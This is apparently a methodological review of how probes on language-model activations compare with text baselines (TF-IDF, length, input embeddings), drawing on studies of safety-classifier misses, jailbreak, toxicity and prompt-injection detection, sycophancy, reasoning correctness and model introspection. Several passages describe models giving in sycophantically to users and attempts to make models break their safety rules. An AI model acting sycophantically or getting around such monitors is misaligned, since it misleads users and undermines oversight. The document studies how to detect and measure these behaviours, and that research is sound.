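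The key measure is the caught share, the fraction of the unsafe items the safety classifier missed that the probe catches. The text baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores for single words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters. It uses the same data splits and threshold as the probe. Across three safety classifiers and two datasets, the probe's caught share was between 0.291 and 0.806, and the baseline's was between 0.066 and 0.558. The smallest gap between them was 21.6 points.

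One likely reason for the large gap is that the safety classifier has already processed the same text and blocked the items with obvious wording, leaving the unsafe items whose wording helped least in detecting them. Sandoval and Topcu note that they didn't repeat the test on harmful prompts, so both papers can be right.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Sandoval and Topcu tried a third input, the safety classifier's own confidence score. It came within 5.1 points of the hidden-state probe on overall agreement with the policy, but was 10.1 to 47.9 points behind on caught share. A weak predictor's confidence is rarely high enough to reverse a verdict, so differences look larger in caught share than in overall agreement.

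Sandoval and Topcu used held-out data to choose the probe's regularisation strength, which controls how small the weights stay, but left the text classifier at its default setting, so it's unclear how much better a tuned baseline would do. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same selection rule for probes, TF-IDF classifiers and text-embedding classifiers.

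### Toxicity, jailbreaks and sentiment

Word counts also do better on some concepts than others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* is mainly about moving probes from one model to another without new labels, and it compares TF-IDF with the transferred probes. It also reports how well each probe does on the model it was trained on, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Label (AUROC) | TF-IDF | Probe on original model | Probe transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B |
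|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 most predictive TF-IDF words, so word counts are, unsurprisingly, enough to detect them. A probe score of 0.974 on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that the model represents jailbreaking itself. On sentiment, the original probe leads by 0.141.

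In the moderation row, TF-IDF beats the transferred probe by 0.038 but trails the original probe by 0.016. Transfer loses some accuracy, so comparing TF-IDF with transferred probes tends to understate what the original activations contain.

### How many labels the baseline gets

The earlier result that TF-IDF's toxicity score rises with more labels comes from a wider test in the same paper. That test's full-data scores differ slightly from those in the table above.

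| Training labels | Toxicity (AUROC) | Sentiment (AUROC) | Jailbreaking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.842 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.614 | 0.934 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.967 |
| All | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.982 |

For toxicity, "all" means about 5,082 labels. Only about 7.5% of the texts are toxic, so 500 labels include roughly 38 toxic examples and the full set includes about 383. Thirty-eight examples are too few to cover the range of toxic words, but jailbreaks share a small set of distinctive words, so even a hundred labels help a lot.

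The number of training labels can change the conclusion. The transferred toxicity probe outscores TF-IDF by 0.116 when TF-IDF has 500 labels, but by only 0.048 when TF-IDF has all the labels. Someone who has 500 labels and wants the best detector should give both methods those 500. But a test of whether the probe's score requires more than surface features should give the baseline as many labels as possible, even if the probe needs fewer.

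*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) uses a small dataset of 1,128 exam and student questions, sorted into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of cognitive demand that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for TF-IDF and 16.7% for chance. Questions at each level tend to use typical verbs, such as "define" or "design", which helps explain the high TF-IDF baseline.

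The 17-point margin is sizeable, but TF-IDF had only about 157 training questions per level, and more questions might have narrowed the margin. A classifier on sentence embeddings, which come from a neural network trained to represent whole sentences, scored just 62%, so a more sophisticated text baseline isn't always stronger.

### Which text the baseline gets

A baseline can also do badly because it isn't given all the text that the probe's network has processed. This is easy to overlook when the label describes the model's response rather than the user's prompt.

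*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied whether a model gives in when a user pushes back. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, the user objects, and the assistant replies again. GPT-5 judged from the text whether the last reply was sycophantic. The probe used the model's internal state at the end of the conversation, while TF-IDF used the text of the responses.

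| Model and type of sycophancy | Probe (AUROC) | TF-IDF (AUROC) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Baez and colleagues balanced the average length of the conversations, but they couldn't remove the differences in wording, since sycophancy depends largely on what the reply says. They had also cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the model had given in. One sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and a word-count classifier needs little more than that to identify it as sycophantic. Each run had about 100 test conversations, so the three smallest margins could easily be noise.

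The probes' margin over TF-IDF shows only that TF-IDF on the responses misses something. It doesn't support their conclusion that the probes, particularly on Llama, must capture at least a little structure that isn't recoverable from the text. The activations are computed from the text, and GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading it, so a good enough reader could recover any such structure. For Llama's opinion replies, the missing information might be in the user's messages, which the probe's network processed but TF-IDF did not.

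A fair baseline gets all the text that the network has processed up to the token where the probe reads, and nothing after it. Sandoval and Topcu follow this rule by giving TF-IDF both the prompt and the response, the same text that the safety classifier receives. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. Its TF-IDF baseline is narrower and gets only the latest output from the agent's tools. This tests whether the words in that output are enough to detect an injection, but a probe could beat this baseline just by using words from earlier in the conversation.

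The rule matters most when a model reasons in writing before it answers. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), a model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasons, a probe predicts its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a baseline on the input text. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the activations at that point add little or nothing beyond the baseline.

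After the reasoning, the probe reaches 0.976. This score isn't comparable with the baseline's 0.631, because by then the activations also carry information from the explanation the model has just written. Mendi and Bent warn that probes at this position may only recover that explanation. A proper baseline for the later score would include the reasoning text, and it could score far higher than 0.631.

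Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicts this version's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. The gap can't come from generated text, because the model hasn't written any yet. The activations contain a decision that word counts can't reproduce, though the model could still have reached it by using surface cues in a more complicated way.

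## Reasoning-correctness probes against the length of the text

When a language model works through a maths problem in writing, a probe on its activations can often predict whether the final answer will be right. The length of the working is a much simpler predictor, because long solutions are wrong more often than short ones. Activations encode length in several ways, so part of a correctness probe's score may come from length, just as part of a harmfulness probe's score may come from phrases such as "how to".

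### How activations come to contain length

A text's length is easy to recover from the sum of its token vectors, because a text with twice as many tokens has a sum about twice as large. The average of the vectors still carries some information about length, though less, because the averages of longer texts tend to lie closer to the overall mean. If token vectors vary independently around that mean, the average of a 100-token text is typically twice as far from it as the average of a 400-token text.

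A linear probe can't compute this distance, but it can use any dimension whose value drifts up or down as a text goes on. Transformers probably have such dimensions, because they receive information about each token's position to track word order. The last token's state may therefore contain an estimate of how many tokens came before it.

The design of some probes also gives them access to the text's length. The correctness probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained reads one hidden state per solution step and attaches a learned position vector to each. By the last step, it therefore has access to the number of steps, regardless of what the hidden states contain. Another of their classifiers sums activations over up to 16,384 tokens, so its sums tend to grow with the solution's length.

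### Why length predicts correctness

The most obvious link between length and correctness is difficulty, since hard problems take more working and models get them wrong more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ranked answers from eight open models by length alone, treating shorter answers as more likely to be right. The AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended competition maths, where length follows difficulty over a wide range, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would therefore be more accurate than length on any of these multiple-choice benchmarks, but could be less accurate than length on maths.

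Token limits create a second link between length and correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed a small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, while 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct with a limit of 448. Many of the "wrong" labels under the tighter limit meant only that the model had run out of tokens, and any feature that tracks length can predict such labels.

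The way the text is prepared can also make its length depend on the label. To stop the probe from seeing the right number, Kirin originally cut answers where that number first appeared. Only answers that contained the number could be cut this way, so the length of the remaining text depended on the label.

### Correctness probes on long maths solutions

Subhnil and colleagues sampled 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and trained a probe on the hidden states at those steps to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The training and test data had no problems in common.

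Their text baseline uses eleven features of the written solution, including the number and average length of its sentences, the position of the final answer, and how often the model checks its work or backtracks. They fitted both a logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on these features. Gradient-boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and they can capture thresholds and combinations of features that a logistic regression misses.

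| Predictor of a correct answer (AUROC) | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Text features, boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe after controls for length and four other variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The probe beats the boosted trees by 0.035 and 0.036 at the two sizes. The confidence intervals exclude zero, but both leads are below the 0.05 that the team had required in advance. The probe would have passed at both sizes against the logistic regression, which it beats by 0.059 and 0.071. The boosted trees are the stronger baseline and the fairer one, because the probe is a four-layer transformer with more than 15 million weights.

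Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the trees' AUROC to about 0.815 and 0.813, barely above that of the probe alone. The probe's score therefore already contains nearly all the predictive information in these text features, and a little more.

For the last row of the table, the team removed from the probe's output whatever a linear regression could predict from the solution's length, the problem's difficulty and source, the answer's length, and whether the answer was a number. This left scores of 0.729 and 0.722. They should be compared with chance, which they clearly exceed, rather than with the text baseline's higher scores, because that baseline kept its information about length.

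### A rule that finds the failing step from length alone

Subhnil and colleagues also looked for the step where each wrong solution failed. They had the model continue from many points in the solution, mostly 8 or 16 times each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one after which the success rate was at or below 0.1 and stayed there at every later point they tested. Some wrong solutions have no failing step, because the model either had almost no chance from the start or could still have recovered at the end.

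The baseline is a rule with one adjustable number, f. For a solution with L steps, it predicts that the failing step is

t = round(f(L − 1)).

With f = 0.75, for example, it picks step 15 of a 21-step solution. The team used other problems to choose the f that put the most predictions within two steps of the labelled step.

The rule does well because failing steps tend to come about three quarters of the way through. The scoring is also lenient. The models had about 16,000 tokens per solution, or at most about 40 steps, so a five-step window covers a good part of many solutions.

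On the 4B model, the team trained a probe to identify the failing step given the whole solution. It was right for 46.3% of 2,289 held-out solutions, against 46.9% for the rule, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. On a separate set of labels, the probe scored 42.9% and the rule 44.6%. On the 8B model, the only probe the team tested reached at most 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule.

The probe was not just reproducing the rule, though, because exactly one of the two was right on about a third of the solutions, and these cases were split about evenly between them. Always picking the right one in these cases would give an overall accuracy of about 64%. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting (interval 0.2 to 5.0) and by 1.7 points under the other, where the interval included zero.

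These results give little evidence that the probes can find the failing step, but they don't show that the hidden states lack the information. The labels are noisy, and even those based on 16 continuations agreed with a more thorough reference only 75% of the time. In about half of the solutions, the hidden state used for the final step came from an earlier step because of an indexing error. The rule also had a small advantage, because the team fitted f directly to the scoring measure but trained the probe on a different objective.

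One classifier did meet the required margin, but only on the 8B model. Given a wrong solution, it predicts whether the problem was beyond the model from the start or one step spoiled a solvable attempt. It beat the strongest of twelve baselines, some of which used solution lengths, by 0.055 on the 8B model and 0.049 on the 4B model. These two results are much the same, because just reordering the rows of the data moved a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01.

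### A classifier that sees only the length

A length-only logistic regression computes p = σ(aℓ + b), where ℓ is the length. Because σ is increasing, ranking texts by p ranks them by length, in reverse if a is negative. The AUROC is therefore the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive text is longer, or shorter if a is negative.

A logistic regression on length misses any relationship that changes direction. If very short and very long answers both tend to be wrong, it could score close to 0.5 while a decision tree did well. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, checked for this on 444 programming tasks. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and predicted whether the code would pass its tests.

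| Predictor (AUROC) | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt length, random forest | 0.642 |
| Prompt length, boosted trees | 0.649 |
| Prompt length, small neural network | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Probe | 0.881 |
| Probe after removing prompt length | 0.842 |

None of the nonlinear models improved on logistic regression, so prompt length in any form predicts correctness far less well than the probe. Other surface features might come closer. The tasks range from easy to hard, and their wording may reveal the difficulty, but Di Cicco reports no word-count baseline. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt. If it failed some tasks because they needed longer programs, the probe could score well by predicting program length, which prompt length doesn't measure.

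A length baseline's overall score can also differ greatly from its scores within individual groups. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, trained probes to tell sources with sound methodology from sources with impressive but inappropriate jargon. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.81 over all their data, but 0.49 within venture capital, 0.85 within marketing and 0.94 within public health. The average prompt lengths of the two classes differed by 5 tokens in venture capital and by 41 in public health.

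A probe that beats a length-only classifier, such as one scoring 0.88, may still be combining length with other information. To measure how well the probe does without length, researchers either remove length from its inputs or compare texts of equal length.

### Subtracting length from the activations

Residualisation removes from each activation dimension the part that length predicts. For dimension j of text i, Di Cicco fits

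h_ij = a_j + b_j ℓ_i + r_ij

by least squares on the training texts, which gives b_j = Cov(h_j, ℓ) / Var(ℓ). The new probe sees only the residuals, r_ij = h_ij − a_j − b_j ℓ_i. The test texts use the same a_j and b_j, so they have no influence on the fit. On the training texts, every residual dimension then has zero correlation with length, and so does any weighted sum of the dimensions, including the one that a linear probe computes.

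The code probe's score fell by 0.039, from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone beats chance by much more, 0.157, so most of the predictive information in length was also available from the rest of the activations.

**Information about length can remain after residualisation.** A dimension can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it nonlinearly. For example, if five texts have lengths ℓ from 1 to 5 and a dimension equals (ℓ − 3)², its values are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so residualisation subtracts only the average, 2, and the residuals still separate the shortest and longest texts from the others. In reasoning data, a linear probe could use such a dimension to pick out solutions of unusual length. Althoubi cites Vashurin and colleagues' warning that a linear fit may be insufficient for multi-step reasoning.

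One remedy is to add ℓ², log ℓ or length bins to the regression, and then check whether a nonlinear model can still predict length from the residuals. This matters less for the code result than for most, because even the nonlinear length-only models scored below 0.66, so leftover length alone could not produce a score of 0.842.

**Residualising against length can remove genuine signal.** Suppose an activation dimension h records a problem's difficulty, d, perfectly and does not encode length. Length depends on difficulty plus unrelated variation, e, with the same variance, so ℓ = d + e. Regressing h on ℓ gives a slope of b = ½, and the residual is d − ½(d + e) = ½(d − e). Its correlation with difficulty falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. This happens because difficulty influences both h and length, so removing the part of h that length predicts also removes information about difficulty.

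Something similar probably happened to the methodology probes. Pradhan and Goley used OLMo 3.1 32B, training each probe on one of the three domains and testing it on another. They then fitted a direction in the activations that predicts prompt length and projected it out, using h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is the unit vector in that direction. This lowered the average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79.

The drop of 0.13 may not be due entirely to length. Length had no relationship with the label in venture capital, so a probe trained there was unlikely to rely on it. Yet that probe fell from 0.98 to 0.80 when tested on marketing, and from 0.925 to 0.72 on public health. In those two domains, prompts with sound methodology were longer, so a direction that predicts length may also capture methodology. Removing it would then remove part of what the probe was meant to find.

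Projecting out the direction that best predicts length can also leave some length information behind, because other directions may correlate with length too. Regressing every dimension on length avoids this problem, at least for linear relationships.

Removing a nuisance variable can raise a probe's score. When Pradhan and Goley removed the density of technical jargon, the average AUROC rose from 0.830 to 0.927 on Qwen 32B and fell from 0.917 to 0.890 on OLMo. The unsound sources had more jargon than the sound ones in two domains and less in the third, so a probe that relied on jargon could make errors when applied to a different domain. Pradhan and Goley also note that removing one variable leaves related ones in place, such as the number of sentences and the amount of punctuation.

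A residualised score can therefore be too high or too low, and the drop from the original score doesn't measure how much the original probe relied on length. If the score stays high and the data retain little nonlinear information about length, that is still good evidence that the probe uses something other than length, but a large drop is harder to interpret.

### Comparing texts of equal length

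Matching on exact length avoids the regression altogether. If sᵢ is the predictor's score for text i and yᵢ its label, the measure is

P(sᵢ > sⱼ | yᵢ > yⱼ and ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ),

the share of equal-length pairs that the predictor puts in the right order. For yes-or-no labels this is AUROC restricted to pairs of equal length. It doesn't matter whether length has a linear or nonlinear effect, since length is the same for both texts in a pair and a length-only predictor can only tie.

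*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) used this measure for probes that predict how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, human annotators found in a sentence. The probes take sentence embeddings from three pre-trained models as input. Length is an especially strong baseline for this task because longer sentences naturally contain more propositions.

They also report a partial correlation, which adjusts for length. If ρ_sy is the correlation between score and label, and ρ_sℓ and ρ_yℓ are their correlations with length, the standard formula is

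ρ_sy·ℓ = (ρ_sy − ρ_sℓ ρ_yℓ) / √((1 − ρ_sℓ²)(1 − ρ_yℓ²)).

This has the same weakness as residualisation, because it removes only a straight-line relationship, in this case between ranks.

| Predictor of the number of propositions | Rank correlation | Partial correlation | Equal-length pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | about 0 | ties only |
| Counter based on parts of speech | 0.659 | −0.18 | 41.6 |
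| Count of verbs and event nouns | 0.570 | −0.06 | 48.3 |
| Probe, Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.40 | 66.9 |
| Probe, Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.789 | 0.46 | 71.0 |
| Probe, MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.49 | 69.8 |

On pairs of equal length, all three probes score well above the 50% expected by chance, so they detect more than length, even though counting tokens beats two of them on the raw correlation. The two counters inspired by linguistic theory look useful until length is held constant, and then they do no better than chance.

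Matching pairs by exact length leaves most of the data unused. The 539 test sentences form about 145,000 pairs, and only 2,341 of them have equal lengths and different labels. Exact matches are probably rarer among long sentences, so the result may be weaker evidence about them. Allowing a difference of a few tokens would give more pairs but would control for length less strictly.

Steps within a text can also be matched by position. On the 8B model, the correctness probe of Subhnil and colleagues gave lower confidence at the failing step than at the other steps of the same solution, by 0.035 on average. When the failing step was compared only with steps at a similar relative position, the difference was 0.005. On the 4B model, matching reduced the difference from 0.021 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent drop in confidence at the failing step was therefore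 due to that step's usual position in the solution.

Another option is to read the same amount of text from every solution. Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning on a synthetic logic task, and only from solutions that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. But the probe could still detect hard questions. On a second set of questions, a baseline that combined token probabilities with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

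Kirin then compared right and wrong solutions to the same question, which holds both the difficulty and the length of the prompt constant. The probe scored the right solution higher in 74% of held-out pairs, though there were only 73 pairs. On the second set of questions, the effect was strongest in pairs where the wrong solution would state an answer first. The activations may already contain some information about how much text the model will eventually write, even though a fixed window doesn't show it.

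### Features that stand in for length

A classifier can still use text length when length isn't one of its inputs, if other inputs grow with length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to maths problems, and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. Longer solutions contain more of these words, and residualising the count on length lowered the AUROC to 0.474, slightly below chance. The original score therefore isn't good evidence that the model expresses doubt when it is wrong.

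Dividing by length is a weaker correction, because the rate of hedging words can still vary with length, for example if they become more or less frequent as a solution goes on. In a second comparison, Althoubi found that the raw count of hedging words scored 0.815 and the count divided by length scored 0.611.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, encountered the same problem with whole conversations. They tried to predict whether an automated attempt to get a model to break its safety rules would succeed. Their features describe the path a conversation follows through embedding space, with one vector vᵢ for each message. Failed attempts ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, so the number of turns was almost enough to predict the label.

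The classifier had an AUROC of 0.991 both with and without the turn count among its features. When the turn count was removed, the total length of the path, Σ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖, served as a proxy for it, because every additional message adds a term to the sum.

When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of each conversation, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They express the two results in a simple model in which length and shape contribute independently:

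AUROC = Φ(√((d_ℓ² + d_s²) / 2)).

Here d_ℓ and d_s are the distances between the two classes on length and on shape, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a total distance of 3.35, and an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a distance of 0.74 on shape, so length accounts for about 95% of the squared distance.

That percentage is only a rough guide. The six-turn test used only conversations that lasted at least six turns, 2,926 of the original 7,525. Of these, 21.9% were successful attempts, compared with 69.6% in the full set. The test excluded the quick successes, so the lower score reflects a different and possibly harder set of conversations as well as the loss of length as a cue.

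### Length as a legitimate predictor

Length is still a reasonable way to decide which answers to double-check. It is easy to measure and carries information about difficulty, and Althoubi treats it as a real confidence signal. Combining it with a probe also makes sense for this purpose. On GSM8K, Kirin got an AUROC of 0.687 from length, 0.731 from length and token probabilities, 0.745 from hidden states, and 0.797 from all three.

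A claim that the model represents the correctness of its reasoning needs different evidence. The relevant figure from GSM8K is the 0.066 that the hidden states added to the other features (interval 0.021 to 0.112), and even that depends on labels distorted by the token limit. A probe that reads length from the activations detects something they really encode, but not correctness. Althoubi recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside any new confidence signal, because a signal that doesn't beat length hasn't been shown to measure anything more.

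The distinction also matters when the data change. Althoubi compared how well length predicted correctness on one maths benchmark and on four others. Length's AUROC was lower on the other four in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220, and in six of the models it fell more than that of any other signal tested. A correctness probe that relies on length could also become less accurate on a new kind of problem, even if it scored well on held-out problems of the kind it was trained on.

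## Introspection and word-form probes against the input embedding layer

Unlike a length-only classifier, a probe on the input embedding layer (layer 0) uses the words of a text, but without their context. Layer-0 probes are a useful baseline for testing claims that a network has inferred something about its input or itself. For example, two recent studies concluded that language models can monitor their own activations, but layer-0 probes predicted the same labels about as well as the models did, or better.

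### What layer 0 contains

Besides giving related words similar vectors, training stores some information about spelling in layer 0. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) describes probes that predict a token's characters from its layer-0 vector. In three models with large vocabularies, the probes got the first character right more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later character. In Amber-6.7B, which has a smaller vocabulary, accuracy was much lower even for the first character.

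### How pooling changes the baseline

If every prompt ends with the same token, such as a question mark or the marker that opens the model's reply, the final tokens all have the same vector, e, at layer 0. A last-token probe at that layer computes σ(w·e + b), which is the same number for every prompt, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the label. A paper that reports chance at layer 0 and 90% at layer 15 on such data has therefore compared its probe with chance, not with a baseline that uses the words of the prompt.

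Averaging gives a much stronger baseline. If f_v is the share of a text's tokens that are token v, and e_v is that token's vector, the average is h = Σ_v f_v e_v. A linear probe on it computes

w·h + b = Σ_v f_v (w·e_v) + b.

This is a bag-of-words classifier in which token v has the weight w·e_v. An ordinary bag-of-words classifier learns each weight separately. Here the 4,096 numbers in w (for Llama-3-8B) determine the weights of about 128,000 tokens, so a word that never occurred in the training texts gets a weight close to those of similar words. We can call this a soft bag of words. It isn't always stronger than plain counts. Bollepally and colleagues found that the two performed about the same in a comparison with their emotion probe.

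In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of pooling on the same data. They had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts with similar sentence structure, one expressing ambition and one not, and trained linear probes on each layer of Llama-3-8B.

| Input to the ambition probe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer 0, last token | close to 50 |
| Layer 0, average of all tokens | 87 |
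| Layer 1, last token | 81 |
| Layer 15, last token | 91 |
| Layer 32, last token | 92 |

The last-token probe at layer 32 beats the last-token probe at layer 0 by about 42 points, but beats the layer-0 average by only 5. Most of the 42-point margin reflects attention copying information from earlier tokens to the last one, which a single layer can do fairly well. One of the ambitious examples begins "I aim to reach a million followers", and words like "aim" and "reach" are strong clues to the label.

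Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the models still go beyond a bag of words, because averaging fails on longer texts. They used 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. The last-token probe's output rose and fell with the concept, while the output of a probe on the running average of all tokens so far did not. But both probes read layer 13, and the running average mixes each sentence with everything before it. A layer-0 average over the current sentence alone would be a fairer baseline, and might well follow the concept too.

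A baseline for a label about a single word is best taken at the word itself. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-3B for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. Accuracy was above 90% at individual tokens in the early layers, above 80% at the word's last token, and below 80% at the last token of the prompt. A layer-0 baseline at the end of the prompt would miss the letter-count information because the word isn't at that position.

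### When layer 0 also contains length

Some older transformers, including GPT-2 and BERT, add a learned position vector p_t to each token vector before the first layer. Common software returns layer 0 with these vectors already added. The last token of a text with T tokens then has the vector e + p_T, where e is its token vector, so if all prompts end with the same token, a layer-0 probe on that token can only classify by length. If the probe uses the average over all tokens instead, the position vectors contribute (1/T) Σ p_t, which also depends only on T.

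Llama and Qwen models apply position inside the attention mechanism, so their layer 0 has no position vectors. The average of their layer-0 vectors still contains a little information about text length, as any average of word vectors does. For GPT-2 or BERT, it makes sense to read the token vectors before the positions are added and to report a length-only baseline separately, because a good layer-0 score could otherwise come from either words or length.

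### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used layer-0 probes to re-examine a test of introspection by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). The test uses short first-person descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. The experimenters run the model on each text, record its hidden states, and project them onto a chosen direction. They sort the projections into two clusters and label each text by its cluster. In a fresh run, the model gets some labelled texts in its prompt and has to predict the labels of new ones.

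Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model can monitor its activations, because the labels come from those activations. But the activations are computed from the text, so a model could learn the labels as it would in any text classification task, from what the texts in each group have in common.

One set of directions comes from principal component analysis, which finds those along which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues computed these from 900 texts and kept another 600 for the tests. They trained linear probes on averaged layer-0 vectors to predict the labels, using 100, 200, 300 or 400 examples, and compared the probes with the model given the same number of examples.

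For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the layer-0 probes matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy on labels from the first component, and other components gave similar results. On the 70B version, the layer-0 probes predicted the first component's labels almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the labels may follow some property of the texts, possibly one as simple as sentence length. A length-only classifier would be a quick test of whether sentence length predicts the labels.

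The other directions come from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before training this probe, which gave a direction with no particular meaning. The new labels still came from the model's activations, so a model that could read those activations could in principle predict them. But the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the majority class.

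This result is consistent with the model having relied on the meaning of the texts, but it is weaker evidence than the layer-0 result because an arbitrary direction may just be hard to learn from a few hundred examples. It would help to test a layer-0 probe on the shuffled labels too. If the probe succeeded, the labels would be learnable from the text, and the model's failure would need another explanation.

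### Predicting which belief wins

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a prompt contradicts a fact that the model knows. One prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked, when the model's own answer would be Paris. The study measures how strongly each answer is present in the hidden states. It inserts a hidden state into a second prompt, lets the model continue, and checks whether the answer appears in the output. The strength of answer b is

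BD(b) = (1 / nL) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(i, ℓ, b),

where n is the number of generated tokens, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the answer appears and 0 if it doesn't. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the strengths into three classes and asked the model to predict the class from 30 labelled examples.

The layer-0 probes received only the embeddings of two names. One version used the subject and the contradicting answer (George Auriol and London), and the other used the two answers (Paris and London). Neither input showed that the prompt contained a contradiction. The table shows accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of examples from each class.

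| Predictor | Llama-3-70B, known answer | Llama-3-70B, contradicting answer | Gemma-3-27B, known answer | Gemma-3-27B, contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Layer 0, subject and contradicting answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Layer 0, both answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The better probe beats the model by 0.03 to 0.15. The largest gap, for Llama's contradicting answer, falls to 0.03 when the test set keeps its natural mix of classes. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect how common each name is, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably.

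The probes trained on 450 examples and the model had only 30, so the table doesn't show that the probes learn faster. This matters little, because the argument depends only on the labels being predictable from the input. The results also don't rule out introspection, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that they do. The names leave about half of the labels unexplained, and a model that predicted those correctly would be more interesting than one that matched the probe's overall score.

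Layer-0 probes can't help with introspection tests in which researchers add a vector directly to the activations and ask the model whether anything has changed. The text is the same with or without the vector, so any text baseline performs at chance. Singh and colleagues instead compared these injections with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with some concept, with no vector added. When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injected" or "not injected", it never reported an injection in the control trials. It reported one in 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of those with only the obsessive prompt, though the rates varied widely between concepts. Its reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

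### Control tasks for memorised words

A layer-0 probe measures how well the words alone predict a label. A probe on a later layer may also merely memorise a label for each word. For example, a part-of-speech probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without using its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure a probe's ability to memorise labels like this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

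They give each distinct word a random label, so that "walk" might become an adjective everywhere it occurs, and train the same probe on these labels. The random labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

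Hewitt and Liang tested this on 45 part-of-speech tags, using the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
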